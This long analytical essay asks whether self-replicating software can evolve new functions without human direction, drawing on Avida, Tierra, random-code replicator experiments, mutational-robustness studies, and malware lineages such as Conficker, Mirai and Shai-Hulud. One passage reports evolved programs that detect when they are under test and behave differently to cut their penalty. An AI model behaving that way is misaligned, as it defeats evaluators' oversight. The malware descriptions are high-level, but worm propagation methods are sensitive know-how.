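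The researchers could trace every ancestor of a successful program, which biologists can almost never do. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 mutational steps. Of these, 45 improved the program, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. The step just before EQU disabled one of the simpler functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the program that could perform EQU, it lost the ability. Removing any one of 35 of that program's 60 instructions also destroyed EQU. The final mutation produced the function only because dozens of earlier ones had assembled the instructions it needed, mostly for other purposes.

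### What the rewards mean for "without human direction"

EQU was not an undesigned capability, because the experimenters had specified it in advance and offered a large reward for it. In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that completed it would have been harmful without the reward.

Still, Avida's programs had to copy themselves, whereas in ordinary directed search a computer ranks the candidates and copies the winners. A program that computed EQU but copied itself badly could lose out. Humans directed the process through the list of rewards, but nobody specified how to compute EQU. The evolved versions relied on 17 to 43 instructions, and the populations reached them by very different routes.

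I think the result from the EQU-only runs matters most for software on a network, where nobody rewards useful first steps.

In this experiment, a complicated ability could evolve only if simpler versions of it already helped copies to spread. Lenski and colleagues expected critics to say that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions, and replied that this is what evolutionary theory requires. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of Darwin's theory, but it doesn't tell us how often simpler versions of an ability would help code to spread in a network.

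When LaBar and colleagues rewarded the same nine functions, Avida's hand-written ancestor was worse at gaining them than any of the randomly generated replicators of its length. This suggests that the designers had not given Avida a head start by writing an ancestor that evolved well.

Even with random mutations switched off, though, none of the random replicators with 15 or 30 instructions copied itself perfectly, because their own code introduced errors. Many became better replicators as they reproduced. A program doesn't appear to need a clever author to evolve in Avida, and its ability to evolve seems to come mostly from Avida's language and rules. An ordinary programmer could write a suitable ancestor for software that evolves on a network, but ordinary computers don't follow Avida's rules.

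### Parasites in place of larger rewards

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) found that complex functions could evolve in Avida without larger rewards for harder functions. Programs in the experiment could obtain resources by performing any one of nine logical functions, and EQU earned no more than the simplest. Every population began with hosts that could perform only one very simple function. The researchers added parasites to 50 populations and left another 50 without them. A parasite could infect a host if the two had a function in common, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time.

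EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of those without. A host could escape the parasites by switching to a function they couldn't perform. The parasites evolved to perform four or five functions each, so a host that switched back and forth between two easy functions could still be infected. The functions that remained safe were usually harder.

Zaman and colleagues tested whether a varied set of parasites was enough by itself to explain the complex functions that hosts evolved. In one test, they exposed new hosts to a fixed mix of parasites from halfway through the original runs. In another, they replayed the original runs' changing mix of parasites, which didn't respond to the new hosts. Hosts in both tests evolved more complex functions than hosts without parasites, but less complex ones than hosts whose parasites could evolve in response. The evolution of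 hosts and parasites in response to each other therefore seems to have contributed to the complexity.

This comes closer to evolution without human direction, because nobody favoured EQU over easier functions. However, people chose the nine functions that could feed a host, and EQU was one of them.

Like antivirus software, Avida's parasites kept attacking forms they had encountered before. They attacked hosts through what the hosts did, so a host had to do something different to escape. Defences that monitor behaviour would therefore be a closer match to the parasites than pattern-matching scanners, which a virus can escape just by looking different.

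### Self-replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida normally start with a human-written program. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random bytes and set no goals. Their main experiment used 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a language they adapted from Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and nearly all the others do nothing.

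In each round, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the combined program for up to 8,192 steps and splits it back into two. The instructions can change any of the combined program's 128 bytes, so a program can rewrite itself or its partner. A program that happens to copy its own code over its partner's has reproduced, although the system has no command for reproduction.

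Self-replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the whole population, since thousands of near-identical programs compress to a much smaller size than random ones. The takeover rate was about the same without random mutation. In runs of only 128 rounds, a takeover happened 3 times in 1,000, which suggests that few runs contained a successful replicator from the beginning. Even when the researchers planted a working replicator, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time, because other programs could overwrite it before it spread.

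The programming language strongly affected whether replicators emerged. In a version of Forth, an older language, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. That version allows a single byte to copy itself, so a first replicator can arise easily. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no replicator appeared in billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes long. They then designed a variant of SUBLEQ that allowed a 25-byte replicator, but still none appeared.

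Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also used the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor. The first replicators copied themselves a couple of bytes at a time and often formed groups of coexisting variants. More robust replicators usually displaced them later by using the processor's built-in instruction for copying a whole block of memory, though nobody had set this as a goal. The experiment shows that a language can support some evolution without being designed for it. But the programs were only 16 bytes long, and if one tried to use memory outside the pair being run, the simulator redirected it back inside, so a faulty program could not crash anything.

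### Follow-ups from 2026

The 2024 paper concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another, not because of random initialisation or mutation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on this in *BFF*. Two of them, including Agüera y Arcas, had worked on the 2024 paper. The team had since developed a test that checks directly whether a program replicates, without waiting for replicators to take over, and used it to compare interacting programs with randomly generated ones.

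| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs running and rewriting one another | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting programs write shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one extra helpful value included among the instructions | 94,000 |

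Random generation was therefore much faster with a suitable mix of bytes, but about six times slower without one. Someone had to choose the better mixes, although making half the bytes instructions took little ingenuity. The result also held when the random process changed only one byte in 200 at each step. With the best mix, it still needed only 1.9 million programs.

Interaction remained necessary for replicators to spread. When Knierim and colleagues stopped programs from combining previously copied pieces of code into longer ones, replicators still appeared but didn't take over. This fits with an older finding by the computer scientist John Koza, who, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), noticed that random search could find self-replicating programs in the language Lisp.

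The dispute matters more for the origin of life than for malware, because malware writers supply a working replicator at the start. It is more relevant to ask what replicators do once they exist, which Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied directly in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They divided 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes into 32 populations, each with its own polynomial to calculate, such as a quadratic or a cubic. A program that got the right answers had a 100% chance of interacting, less a penalty for running time, while one that failed had a 30% chance. Programs still had to evolve a way to copy themselves, because solving the problem didn't copy them.

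Replication and problem-solving did evolve together. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of solved problems fell as they spread. More compact replicators then replaced them and left bytes free for calculation. Compact replicators also took over when there were no problems to solve, because they survived mutations better, but this took longer. When the researchers removed the block-copying instructions that made compact replication easy, a more complicated replicator evolved that copied itself in a loop, one byte at a time.

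Some programs also evolved to behave differently when the system was testing them. One of the processor's storage slots held the problem's input during a test, which was usually not zero, but always held zero when programs interacted with each other. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to check this slot and stop early if they were in a test, which reduced their penalty for running time. This became more common as the researchers raised the penalty. The researchers had rewarded short running times but hadn't asked for programs that could recognise a test, so this is a good example of an undesigned function.

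As in Avida, programs needed to build on solutions to easier problems to solve harder ones. Populations that couldn't exchange programs solved nothing beyond the simplest class of polynomials. When Cicala and colleagues devoted all 524,288 programs to one problem at a time, the programs solved at most 15 of the easiest problems. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. Drawing 5% of partners from the whole collection of populations did help, by letting solutions to easy problems reach populations working on harder ones. People had supplied that range of problems, as they had Avida's list of rewards.

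### Where the runs level off

Progress in these worlds is often striking at first but usually slows or stops. When Ray's system favoured small programs, the programs in each run shrank to a minimum size and then got no smaller, however long the run continued. The smallest had 22 instructions and could reproduce almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to Messenger. Other runs stopped at 27 or 30 instructions, even though smaller programs were possible.

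Programs didn't become more complex even when selection did not favour small size. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (Standish, 2002) analysed a Tierra run of 6 billion instructions in which longer programs received proportionally more processor time. Programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526. Standish estimated how much of each program mattered from how freely its instructions could change without altering how it interacted with other programs. The ancestor scored about 70, while a program of 397 instructions that appeared in the second half of the run scored about 34, so most of the extra instructions had little effect on these interactions.

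Standish noted that the run wasn't especially long and that real complexity might take much longer to build up. But he also wrote that Tierra and Avida both "ultimately peter out", and reported the common explanation that programs soon exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. Results from Avida fit this explanation. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues followed most closely, programs could perform all nine rewarded functions by step 306 of 344. After that, they could improve only by copying more efficiently.

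The 2026 polynomial experiment also had a ceiling, which Cicala and colleagues attributed partly to the 32-byte limit. But when they increased the number of populations from 32 to 64, programs of the same length evolved solutions to polynomials of up to the sixth degree. The ceiling therefore came at least partly from the range of problems available, and people raised it by widening that range.

In other experiments, the limit is what can mutate. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) describes programs that reproduce by training a neural network to write out their own code. Up to 16 ran at once, selected only by whether they reproduced before newer programs displaced them. Over the course of 500 programs, the average time to reproduce fell from 175 seconds to 41. But only a few settings could change, such as the size of the network and how fast it learned, so the programs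 reproduced faster without gaining new abilities.

Programs that can rewrite all of their own code still can't change the rules of the world they run in. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about *Computational Life*, where a fixed interpreter determines what every byte means. A program on a real computer has the same limit because it can't redesign the processor, so this limit alone doesn't distinguish the experiments from the internet.

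The internet differs from these experimental worlds in ways that could both help and hinder evolution. It is a far richer environment than a sealed block of memory, with a constantly changing population of other software, so programs there might not run out of opportunities so soon. But it lacks much of the help that the experimenters provided. Tierra and Avida introduce copying errors at a useful rate, and a broken program in them only wastes its turn. On a real network, copies are nearly always exact, and a broken program may crash the machine it needs or draw attention to itself. A Tierra run can't show how these effects would balance. Thomas Ray, who created Tierra, later extended it across a network to test his hope that this would provide the complexity a single machine lacked.

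## Experiments on ordinary software and real networks

Ray thought that Tierra's programs stopped becoming more complex because complexity brought no advantage on a single computer. A program of 20 to 60 bytes that only copied itself would always outcompete a more elaborate one, which took longer to copy. To get around this, Ray (1995) suggested in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* that volunteers run Tierra in the background on thousands of networked computers. Its programs would move between the computers and evolve for as long as the volunteers kept Tierra running.

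The computers would be busy at different times, so a program that could find the idle ones would get more processing time. Ray imagined programs migrating around the planet every day to stay where it was night and most of the computers' owners were asleep. The programs would also need a way to avoid all crowding onto the best machine. He hoped to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, when animals diversified rapidly more than 500 million years ago.

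He expected most of the complexity to come from the programs adapting to one another, not from the computers. He pointed out that some tropical rain forests grow on clean white sand yet contain hundreds of thousands of species, because species adapt mainly to one another.

In Network Tierra, as the project became known, nobody would set the programs a goal. Ray argued that breeders can turn poor corn into good corn, but someone who had only ever seen algae could not have set out to breed corn. People would watch what evolved, take out anything that looked useful, and remove its ability to reproduce before using it. The lack of a set goal makes the project more relevant to evolution without human direction than experiments that reward chosen functions.

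### The safeguards

Ray thought freely evolving programs could be dangerous and should always be confined. Tierra's programs could run only on its virtual computer and had no direct access to the real network. When a program moved, Tierra's own software, which did not evolve, carried it to another computer running Tierra.

Ray compared this to email, which crosses the network as harmless data even though the people who write it are unpredictable and sometimes malicious. Email later became a common route for worms, but those worms were code that ordinary computers could run, and Tierra programs were not.

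Ray also promised hard limits on how much data each program could send, and Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project. According to *A network experiment*, Ray borrowed computers from several institutions so that Shimomura could test a running network during a Tierra workshop, but Shimomura chose not to test it there.

### Evolution discards an ability

Ray built the system with Joseph Hart at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto. From January 1997, they started their runs with a program that had ten "cells", or strands of its code running at once. Two reproductive cells copied the program. The other eight, called sensory cells, each collected data about a different computer, and together they identified which one offered the best conditions for the program's offspring.

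For more than a year, the programs kept losing the sensing ability Ray had written as they evolved. In tests in June 1996, the network lost over 90% of the programs that tried to move, and programs soon evolved to stay where they were. Hart fixed the problem that caused the losses. The team also began wiping out every program on a computer from time to time, so a lineage that never moved would eventually die.

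In December 1996, the team ran Tierra on about 140 computers in Japan, the United States, Belgium, England and Switzerland. Sensing should have been valuable there, because Tierra went to sleep whenever a computer's owner touched the keyboard or mouse, and programs that moved to a sleeping computer died. More than a third of the readings the team collected came from sleeping computers. Even so, the programs first simplified their sensing until they were just working through the list of computers, then lost it altogether and chose destinations at random.

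The cause was bugs in the system. One bug let every program see only about the first 15 computers on the list, even when there were 150. After Hart fixed the last of these bugs in November 1997, sensing survived. In hundreds of earlier tests, it had usually disappeared within a day.

I find this before-and-after comparison more convincing than most of the project's later results, because sensing disappeared when it was useless and persisted when it worked, without human direction. The comparison also suggests that a sophisticated function that a person writes into a self-replicator won't last under mutation unless it helps the program leave more copies.

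On the real network, however, Tierra generated too much traffic. Some mutations damaged the code that determined when a program needed fresh data about other computers, and the mutants requested it far too often. Early in a run, this traffic could grow a hundredfold or even a thousandfold. After a complaint in February 1997 that Tierra was congesting the network, the team moved it to computers inside ATR. They removed the command that the mutants had overused, but in a full-scale test that August, Tierra still accounted for up to half of the traffic in and out of some sites. Ray and Hart concluded that even the normal level of activity was too high.

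Evolving programs can therefore cause trouble on a network by losing a function, without gaining any new ability. The containment kept Tierra's programs separate from other software, but the planned traffic limits were not enough. The run in which sensing first survived used only 60 computers, all inside ATR, so it took place on a real network but not an open one.

### What the designers supplied and what evolved

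Once sensing worked, the programs kept it and changed in other ways. Ray (1998) reports in *Functional Sensory System* that evolution sometimes duplicated a section of code, so that the reproductive and sensory cells each used their own copy. The two copies then gradually diverged in structure and function. Biologists believe this process was important in the evolution of complex genomes. Ray and Hart (1999) describe in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* how programs evolved various ways to find processing time on the network.

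The sensory cells later split into two groups that did different parts of the work, increasing the number of cell types from two to three. In *Evolution of Complexity*, Ray called this the first indication that Network Tierra could produce the sort of complexity he was looking for. He measured the project's success by an increase in cell types, but the system didn't reward programs for having more of them. Ray treated cells as different types if they executed different sets of instructions, and acknowledged that such differences could be trivial. So someone had to work out what each group of cells was doing, and software could do only part of that analysis.

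The designers wrote the commands for examining other computers and moving to them, gave the first program its two kinds of cell, and wiped out lineages that stayed put. Their system could also splice code from one program into another when a program was born. Ray and Hart (1999), in *Tierra Tutorial*, explain that it could cut only at the markers between sections of code, to try to keep working pieces whole. This may well have helped produce the duplicated sections.

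The duplicated sections give some support to the idea that programs can evolve by taking in whole pieces of working code, an idea Iliopoulos and colleagues applied to malware. But ordinary machine code has no markers that evolved alongside it to show where one useful piece ends and the next begins. Tierra also made bad splices less harmful, because an instruction that failed badly had no effect.

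It's debatable whether any of this was an undesigned capability. The new ways of finding processing time were variations on an ability that Ray had written, and the third kind of cell was a new way of organising the same work. The duplicated sections come closest, since their functions diverged, but Ray doesn't name any new task in his summary that programs could perform as a result.

A related Avida experiment suggests that specialised cells can arise from nothing, which Ray did not try to show. In *Evolution of Differentiated Expression Patterns in Digital Organisms*, Ofria, Adami and colleagues started with single-strand programs and gave them instructions that could start and stop a second strand. Most populations soon used the second strand. The researchers ran 200 populations in each of three environments, the simplest of which rewarded no logical functions and the most complex 80.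 The two strands diverged more in the environments that rewarded more functions.

The second strand also had a drawback. When both strands used the same stretch of code, a mutation there had to work for both, so fewer mutations were harmless. Populations that could use both strands produced programs about 40% shorter than populations limited to one, but they adapted slightly more slowly.

Ray's digital Cambrian explosion never happened. In 2000, he wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* that digital evolution had "a very limited record of accomplishments". Evolved programs had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information, about as much as a paragraph of plain text. He didn't know whether the obstacle was temporary. In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, he said that digital evolution had certainly not had enough time or space, but that computers might also be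 a poorer medium for evolution than chemistry.

### How much random change ordinary programs tolerate

Network Tierra ran on real computers, but its programs used a language that Ray had designed for evolution. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made random changes to ordinary software instead. They tested 22 programs totaling more than 150,000 lines of code, including 14 programs from production software projects.

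The researchers randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of each program's existing code, then ran the program's tests. They called a change neutral if the program still passed. On average, 36.8% of changes were neutral, and the lowest rate for any program was 21.2%. The results held for both source code, which programmers write, and assembly code, which is a readable form of the processor's instructions.

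One common way to sort a list is to divide it into two parts and sort each part in turn. A mutation that swaps which part the program sorts first is neutral, because the program still produces the same sorted list.

Other changes alter an intermediate result but not the output. Suppose a program adds up some numbers and then checks only whether the total is above 100. A mutation that changes the total from 140 to 150 doesn't affect anything that follows. Programs discard information like this all the time, so the effect of a change deep inside a long calculation has many chances to disappear before it reaches the output.

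Engineers sometimes use this tolerance deliberately. Schulte and colleagues mention one technique that lets servers ignore certain memory errors and keep running, and another that skips some repetitions of a calculation to save time or energy.

### Why the measurements differ so much

The 36.8% figure is more than a hundred times the share of harmless changes measured in redcode, the Core War language. It also seems to contradict Iliopoulos and colleagues' claim that ordinary PC code tolerates mutations in only a fraction of a percent of its length. But the two kinds of measurement are less comparable than they look.

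The type of change probably accounts for much of the difference. Schulte and colleagues only removed or rearranged code already in the program, and they point out that programmers routinely make the same kinds of edit. Random changes to redcode, by contrast, often produce new instructions that make no sense.

The standard for "still works" also differed from Avida's. A mutated program that passed its tests counted as neutral even if it ran more slowly or used more memory. In Avida, a change that slowed a program down would count as harmful, because a program that copies itself more slowly leaves fewer offspring.

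Some of the 36.8% probably had faults that no test caught, but weak tests are unlikely to explain the whole result. Schulte and colleagues found only a limited relationship between a program's tolerance of mutations and how thoroughly its tests covered the code. They also found many neutral variants that behaved differently from the original but still did what its designers had intended.

Program size may also matter. A self-replicator a few dozen instructions long has very little code to spare, whereas a typical application contains a lot of code for situations that rarely occur.

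Neither figure quite applies to malware. A virus or worm on an open network survives as long as its copies keep spreading. It can lose functions that don't affect spreading, but changes that crash the computer or attract attention are likely to stop it. Copying errors also alter individual bits, whereas the experiment moved whole instructions around. The experiment shows that ordinary software is much less brittle than many people assumed, but it didn't measure how often software would survive copying errors.

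### Finding repairs among harmless changes

Harmless changes help evolution only if some of them later turn out to be useful. Schulte and colleagues tested this by planting bugs in 11 programs and holding back the test cases that would reveal them. They generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program, then ran the withheld tests on them. For 8 of the 11 programs, at least one variant passed.

Nobody had selected those variants for fixing the bug. The repairs were already among the changes that had seemed to make no difference, much as theories of neutral evolution would predict. But people still had to supply the test that identified the repairs, and each one restored a function the program was always meant to have.

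The researchers also made the mutations themselves. If each variant needed a single change, producing 5,000 neutral ones would take about 13,600 attempts at the average rate of tolerance. At the illustrative rate of one faulty copy in 125 million, ordinary copying would need about 1.7 trillion copies to produce 13,600 mutants. That estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that copying errors are harmless as often as the researchers' changes were.

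Automated repair tools use a similar process deliberately. They generate changed versions of a faulty program, test them, and repeat until a version behaves correctly. Some make random changes and use evolutionary methods to search for a good combination. Researchers have repaired bugs in real programs this way, and have applied the approach to assembly and machine code as well as source code. Schulte and colleagues think neutral changes partly explain why it works.

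This is a directed search, because the tests define the goal. It shows that randomly rearranging ordinary code can sometimes improve it, without anyone having to understand the improvement in advance. Schulte and colleagues also suggested that the tolerance they had measured might make "unsupervised" software evolution possible. Their experiments didn't test that, since the programs neither copied themselves nor competed to survive.

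### Attempts to evolve malware

A few people have tried to make malware evolve. In *Evolvable Malware* (2009), Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues applied a directed search to Bagle, a well-known virus family. They described their work as the first empirical study of evolution in computer viruses.

The search began with a mostly random population that contained only a few working samples of malware. Noreen and colleagues reported that the search produced both known variants of Bagle and previously unknown ones. Commercial antivirus products detected at least 41% of the final population. Noreen and colleagues claimed that about half of the rest also worked but escaped detection, which would mean that roughly 70% of the population was working malware. They also claimed that the new samples had "significantly different functionality" from the originals.

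The recovery of known variants is the more persuasive result because it suggests that the search could find programs that people had written independently. The evidence for new functions is much weaker. In their entry for a competition for machine-made results that rival human work, Noreen and colleagues describe only one check, whether antivirus products detected the samples. Detection suggests that a sample resembles known malware, but not that it runs, copies itself or does anything new. Failure to detect a sample is even weaker evidence that it works.

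It was also easy to differ from the starting population. So few of the original samples worked that the search could have produced a function none of them had just by rediscovering an old Bagle variant. The researchers' software selected and copied the samples, so they did not have to reproduce by themselves. Even a genuinely new function would therefore have come from a directed search.

Two viruses, W32/Zellome and W32/Flibi, are more relevant to the question because they spread by copying themselves. *Flibi night* (Ferrie, 2011) discusses both. Ferrie, an antivirus researcher at Microsoft, concluded that Zellome could not produce new behaviours, however much it varied. Its author had written all the traits available to it, and they affected only the code that disguised the virus.

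Flibi was a more serious attempt, designed so that changes in the virus could alter what it did and be inherited by its copies. Ferrie accepted that new behaviour might arise in this way, but did not report any. Many of the mutations were lethal. Ferrie also expected the virus to keep losing code until it did only the minimum needed to copy itself. Tierra's programs had also evolved to be smaller when small size was an advantage, and Network Tierra's programs had lost their sensing when it didn't help them.

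Flibi therefore had plenty of the variation that ordinary malware lacks, but that variation also produced broken copies, which is the trade-off that the error threshold describes. Unlike the programs in most laboratory experiments, it also faced software designed to remove it. Ferrie thought its "biggest challenge is simply to survive", because good general-purpose antivirus software could probably wipe it out before it had changed beyond recognition.

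These conclusions came from an analysis of Flibi's code, and Ferrie did not describe following a population through many generations. The virus might conceivably have done better than expected in a large population that nobody was trying to destroy. But its author had worked hard to make it evolve, and the published analysis contains no example of a new function that its copies inherited.

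## The record of real malware families

Most malware authors want their programs to make exact copies, unlike Flibi's author, who wanted a virus that changed. Attackers created over 700,000 malicious programs in 2007 alone, according to Iliopoulos and colleagues, though far from all of them could copy themselves.

This history amounts to a natural experiment. For four decades, viruses and worms have copied themselves across machines with many different owners, while antivirus firms have deleted the ones they recognised. If undirected change often gave ordinary software new functions, analysts should have found examples by now.

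### How analysts reconstruct a family tree

An analyst usually starts with only the malware files, without source code or any account from the author, and has to work out which came from which. The best clue is shared code. *Artificial Intelligence Based Malware Analysis* (2017) points out that malware authors borrow from one another and modify existing programs, which leaves strong parent-child resemblances within a family. Dates are less reliable, because an old version may reach analysts after a newer one.

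Disguises make the comparison harder. Authors commonly "pack" a finished program, which hides its code until it runs, and packing the same program repeatedly produces files that look different. Earlier lineage studies counted every file as a separate version. Ul Haq, Chica and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Lineage in the Wild*, developed a method that avoids this:

1. They sort the files into families, using the names that antivirus products give them.
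2. They run each file in a controlled environment and recover its code once it has unpacked itself.
3. They divide the code into functions, which are self-contained routines, and treat files with the same set of functions as one version.
4. They link each version to the one it most resembles, and add further links where a version seems to combine code from two branches.

The method was tested on 631 releases of 13 open-source programs whose real histories are public. The reconstructed order was 95% accurate on average, but only 64% accurate for Notepad++, a text editor whose development had branched and merged. A typical mistake was swapping consecutive versions, such as placing version 0.60 before 0.59. For two programs, the method picked the second-oldest version as the ancestor. A tree like this is better evidence that two versions are related than of which came first.

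The comparison also ignores the order of instructions within a function, because disguises often change it. It would therefore miss a copying error that swapped two instructions, even if the error changed what the program did.

How strictly researchers compare code can greatly change the number of versions they find. Ul Haq and colleagues found 311 versions of a worm called Allaple when they counted every difference in the code, but only 6 with a looser comparison. The looser comparison found the right number of versions for all 13 open-source programs, and the strict one for only 9, so 6 is probably nearer the truth. But some of the differences the looser comparison ignored could, in principle, have been mutations.

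### Thousands of files, few versions

Ul Haq and colleagues then applied the method to 7,793 malware files from ten families and found only 293 versions. Six of the families show how much the pattern varied:

| Family | Files | Versions | Files in the commonest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaple | 4,000 | 6 | 2,742 |
| Sytro | 1,354 | 6 | 811 |
| Klez | 750 | 64 | 585 |
| IRCbot | 365 | 11 | 338 |
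| Loring | 216 | 2 | 215 |
| Urelas | 206 | 123 | 22 |

Most of the apparent diversity was therefore cosmetic. Allaple had the most distinct files of the ten families but one of the smallest numbers of versions, so counting files would overstate how much it had changed.

When malware families gained functions, they could gain hundreds at once. The earliest version of the Picsys family had 16 functions, and the next version kept all of them and added 351. A copying error doesn't produce 351 working functions, so a programmer almost certainly added them. Alternatively, the researchers may have failed to unpack the earlier file completely, which would make it look like a smaller ancestor.

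About two-thirds of the 293 versions consisted of a single file. Such a file could be a mutant created by a copying error, a test version that its author soon abandoned, or a common version of which collectors caught only one copy. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that experimentation by the malware's developers or patchy collection could explain the single-file versions of Urelas, which make up just over half of the total. They didn't look for copying errors, so their study doesn't show how many of the single files, if any, were mutants.

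Vlachos, Ilioudis and Papanikolaou (2012), in *On the Evolution of Malware Species*, analysed the WildList, a regularly published list of malware that its contributors had found spreading among ordinary users. In July 1993, the ten largest families made up 38% of the malware on the list. By January 2010, the ten largest made up 77%.

A few malware families multiplied while most others died out. This was natural selection in a sense, because families differed in how well they survived and new versions inherited most of their code from old ones, but programmers supplied the variation. Vlachos and colleagues concluded that malware writing had become a profession, and that attackers now had better chances extending a well-maintained program than writing a new one.

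The researchers had to group malware by name instead of comparing the code, and the WildList doesn't record how many machines each program infected. A family with many entries may therefore have had prolific authors but caused few infections.

### Accidental changes

The cases closest to undirected change come from Iliopoulos and colleagues, including Péter Ször, who worked at the antivirus firm Symantec. They describe the cases of random damage as verified but give no references for them and no figures on how far the variants spread.

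| Case | What changed | Did copies inherit it? | Could the program do anything new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W95/CIH, a Windows virus | Random damage to code it didn't need | Yes, if the damaged copy spread | No, but most scanners missed it |
| Word macro viruses | A fault in Word corrupted their code at random | Yes, if the virus could still copy itself | No new function reported |
| Merged macro viruses | Macros from two viruses ended up in one document | Probably, if they went on spreading together | It had the functions of both viruses, but no others |
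| Pinfi, a virus that infected worms | The virus and the worm became a combined program | Probably, while the two stayed together | The virus could reach new places by using the worm's abilities |

Word macro viruses came closest to meeting the conditions for evolution. Macros are small programs stored inside documents, and many macro viruses contained an instruction to continue running after an error. Word therefore often skipped the damaged parts, so a virus could lose much of its code and still spread. For a while, Word was producing thousands of mutants, many of which may have been able to reproduce.

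Even so, Iliopoulos and colleagues mention no variant that could do anything its ancestor couldn't. That isn't very surprising, because Schulte and colleagues found no repair for some of their planted bugs even among 5,000 harmless variants of one program. A few thousand macro variants, probably divided among many viruses, is a small sample in comparison.

Merging is a more promising source of new abilities because it combines parts that already work. The best example is Pinfi, a virus that normally spread from file to file. When it infected a worm, it could travel with the worm, and security products sometimes failed to recognise the infected worm. The combination helped both programs, and presumably neither author had planned it.

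Whether this counts as an undesigned capability is debatable. Pinfi's author wrote it to infect other programs, and it infected a worm just as it would have infected a word processor. The combination was new, but each of its abilities came from one of the two authors.

These mergers give some support to the idea that malware could evolve by reusing working code. For abilities to build up, though, a merged program would have to keep spreading as a unit, merge again and sometimes benefit from the new merger. Iliopoulos and colleagues report no lineage that did so, only single mergers of two programs.

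### Conficker and Mirai

Other malware families have gained plenty of new functions, and their histories show where those functions came from.

Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, went through several versions in about five months. The second version could spread in more ways than the first. Later ones let infected machines pass updates directly to one another, which made it harder for defenders to cut them off from the worm's operators. The worm's developers were following what the defenders did and releasing new versions in response, though someone who watched only the infected machines might have thought the worm was evolving by itself. When the developers stopped, the worm gained no new functions, but it kept infecting machines for years.

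Mirai's many variants came from programmers working separately on the same code. In 2016, the original malware took over internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers and used them to flood websites with traffic. One of its creators published the source code that autumn, and other people soon released variants that attacked more kinds of device. Some variants also used the devices for other purposes, such as mining cryptocurrency. Three men later pleaded guilty in a US court to creating the original.

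### Shai-Hulud and its successors

The most detailed recent example is the Shai-Hulud worm. It spreads through npm, a public registry of packages of JavaScript code that programmers build into their own software. The worm steals the credentials developers use to publish packages, then publishes infected versions of the packages those developers control.

Shai-Hulud first appeared in September 2025. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), a US government alert, reported over 500 infected packages. A second version followed in November. According to figures from the security firm Datadog, cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it infected 796 packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads. This version could also destroy a user's files if it failed to spread or to send out stolen data.

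In May 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for a third version of the worm. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* reports that this wave began when the attackers hijacked a software project's own release process, whereas earlier waves had begun with a stolen credential. The worm now also wiped the victim's files if someone cancelled a credential it had stolen, and it installed itself in the settings of AI coding tools. But once it had valid credentials, it spread from package to package in the same way as before.

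The next day, the worm's source code appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. ReversingLabs reports that it came with instructions for adapting it and a message from TeamPCP: "Is it vibe coded? Yes. Does it work? Let results speak." "Vibe coded" means an AI model wrote the code from plain-language requests. If the message is true, people may not have written much of the worm themselves, but they still told the model what the worm should do.

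Other attackers began modifying TeamPCP's code within days of its release on GitHub, according to Security Boulevard's *TeamPCP Takes Cover by Releasing Source Code on GitHub, Spurs Copycats* (2026). The publication of Mirai's source code also led to offshoots.

Miasma was the best known of Shai-Hulud's offshoots. iThome's *Miasma蠕蟲原始碼外洩，供應鏈攻擊工具包現身GitHub* reports that on 1 June it infected 32 official packages from the software company Red Hat in 72 seconds. It also targeted more AI coding tools than the May version of Shai-Hulud had. By 9 June, less than a month after Shai-Hulud's source code came out, Miasma's own source code was circulating too, providing a starting point for further variants.

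Another variant, ChainDrop, followed in August. Muncaster (2026) reports more than 400 infected packages in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, reports more than 1,300. In November, a descendant appeared in a package for Ruby, a different programming language (Pandya, 2026, *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem That Steals Credentials*). Like the May version, which introduced both traits, it interfered with AI coding tools and could wipe files when someone cancelled a stolen credential.

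Over 14 months, then, the family gained several functions, branched repeatedly and passed new traits on to its descendants. It is about as close to the popular picture of evolving malware as the record gets. But the evidence about where the changes came from points to people:

- TeamPCP claimed the May version and published its code with instructions for other users.
- The code consists of separate modules that an operator can swap, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026).
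- Phoenix Security distinguished an early copycat from TeamPCP because it used an undisguised copy of the published code and separate servers.
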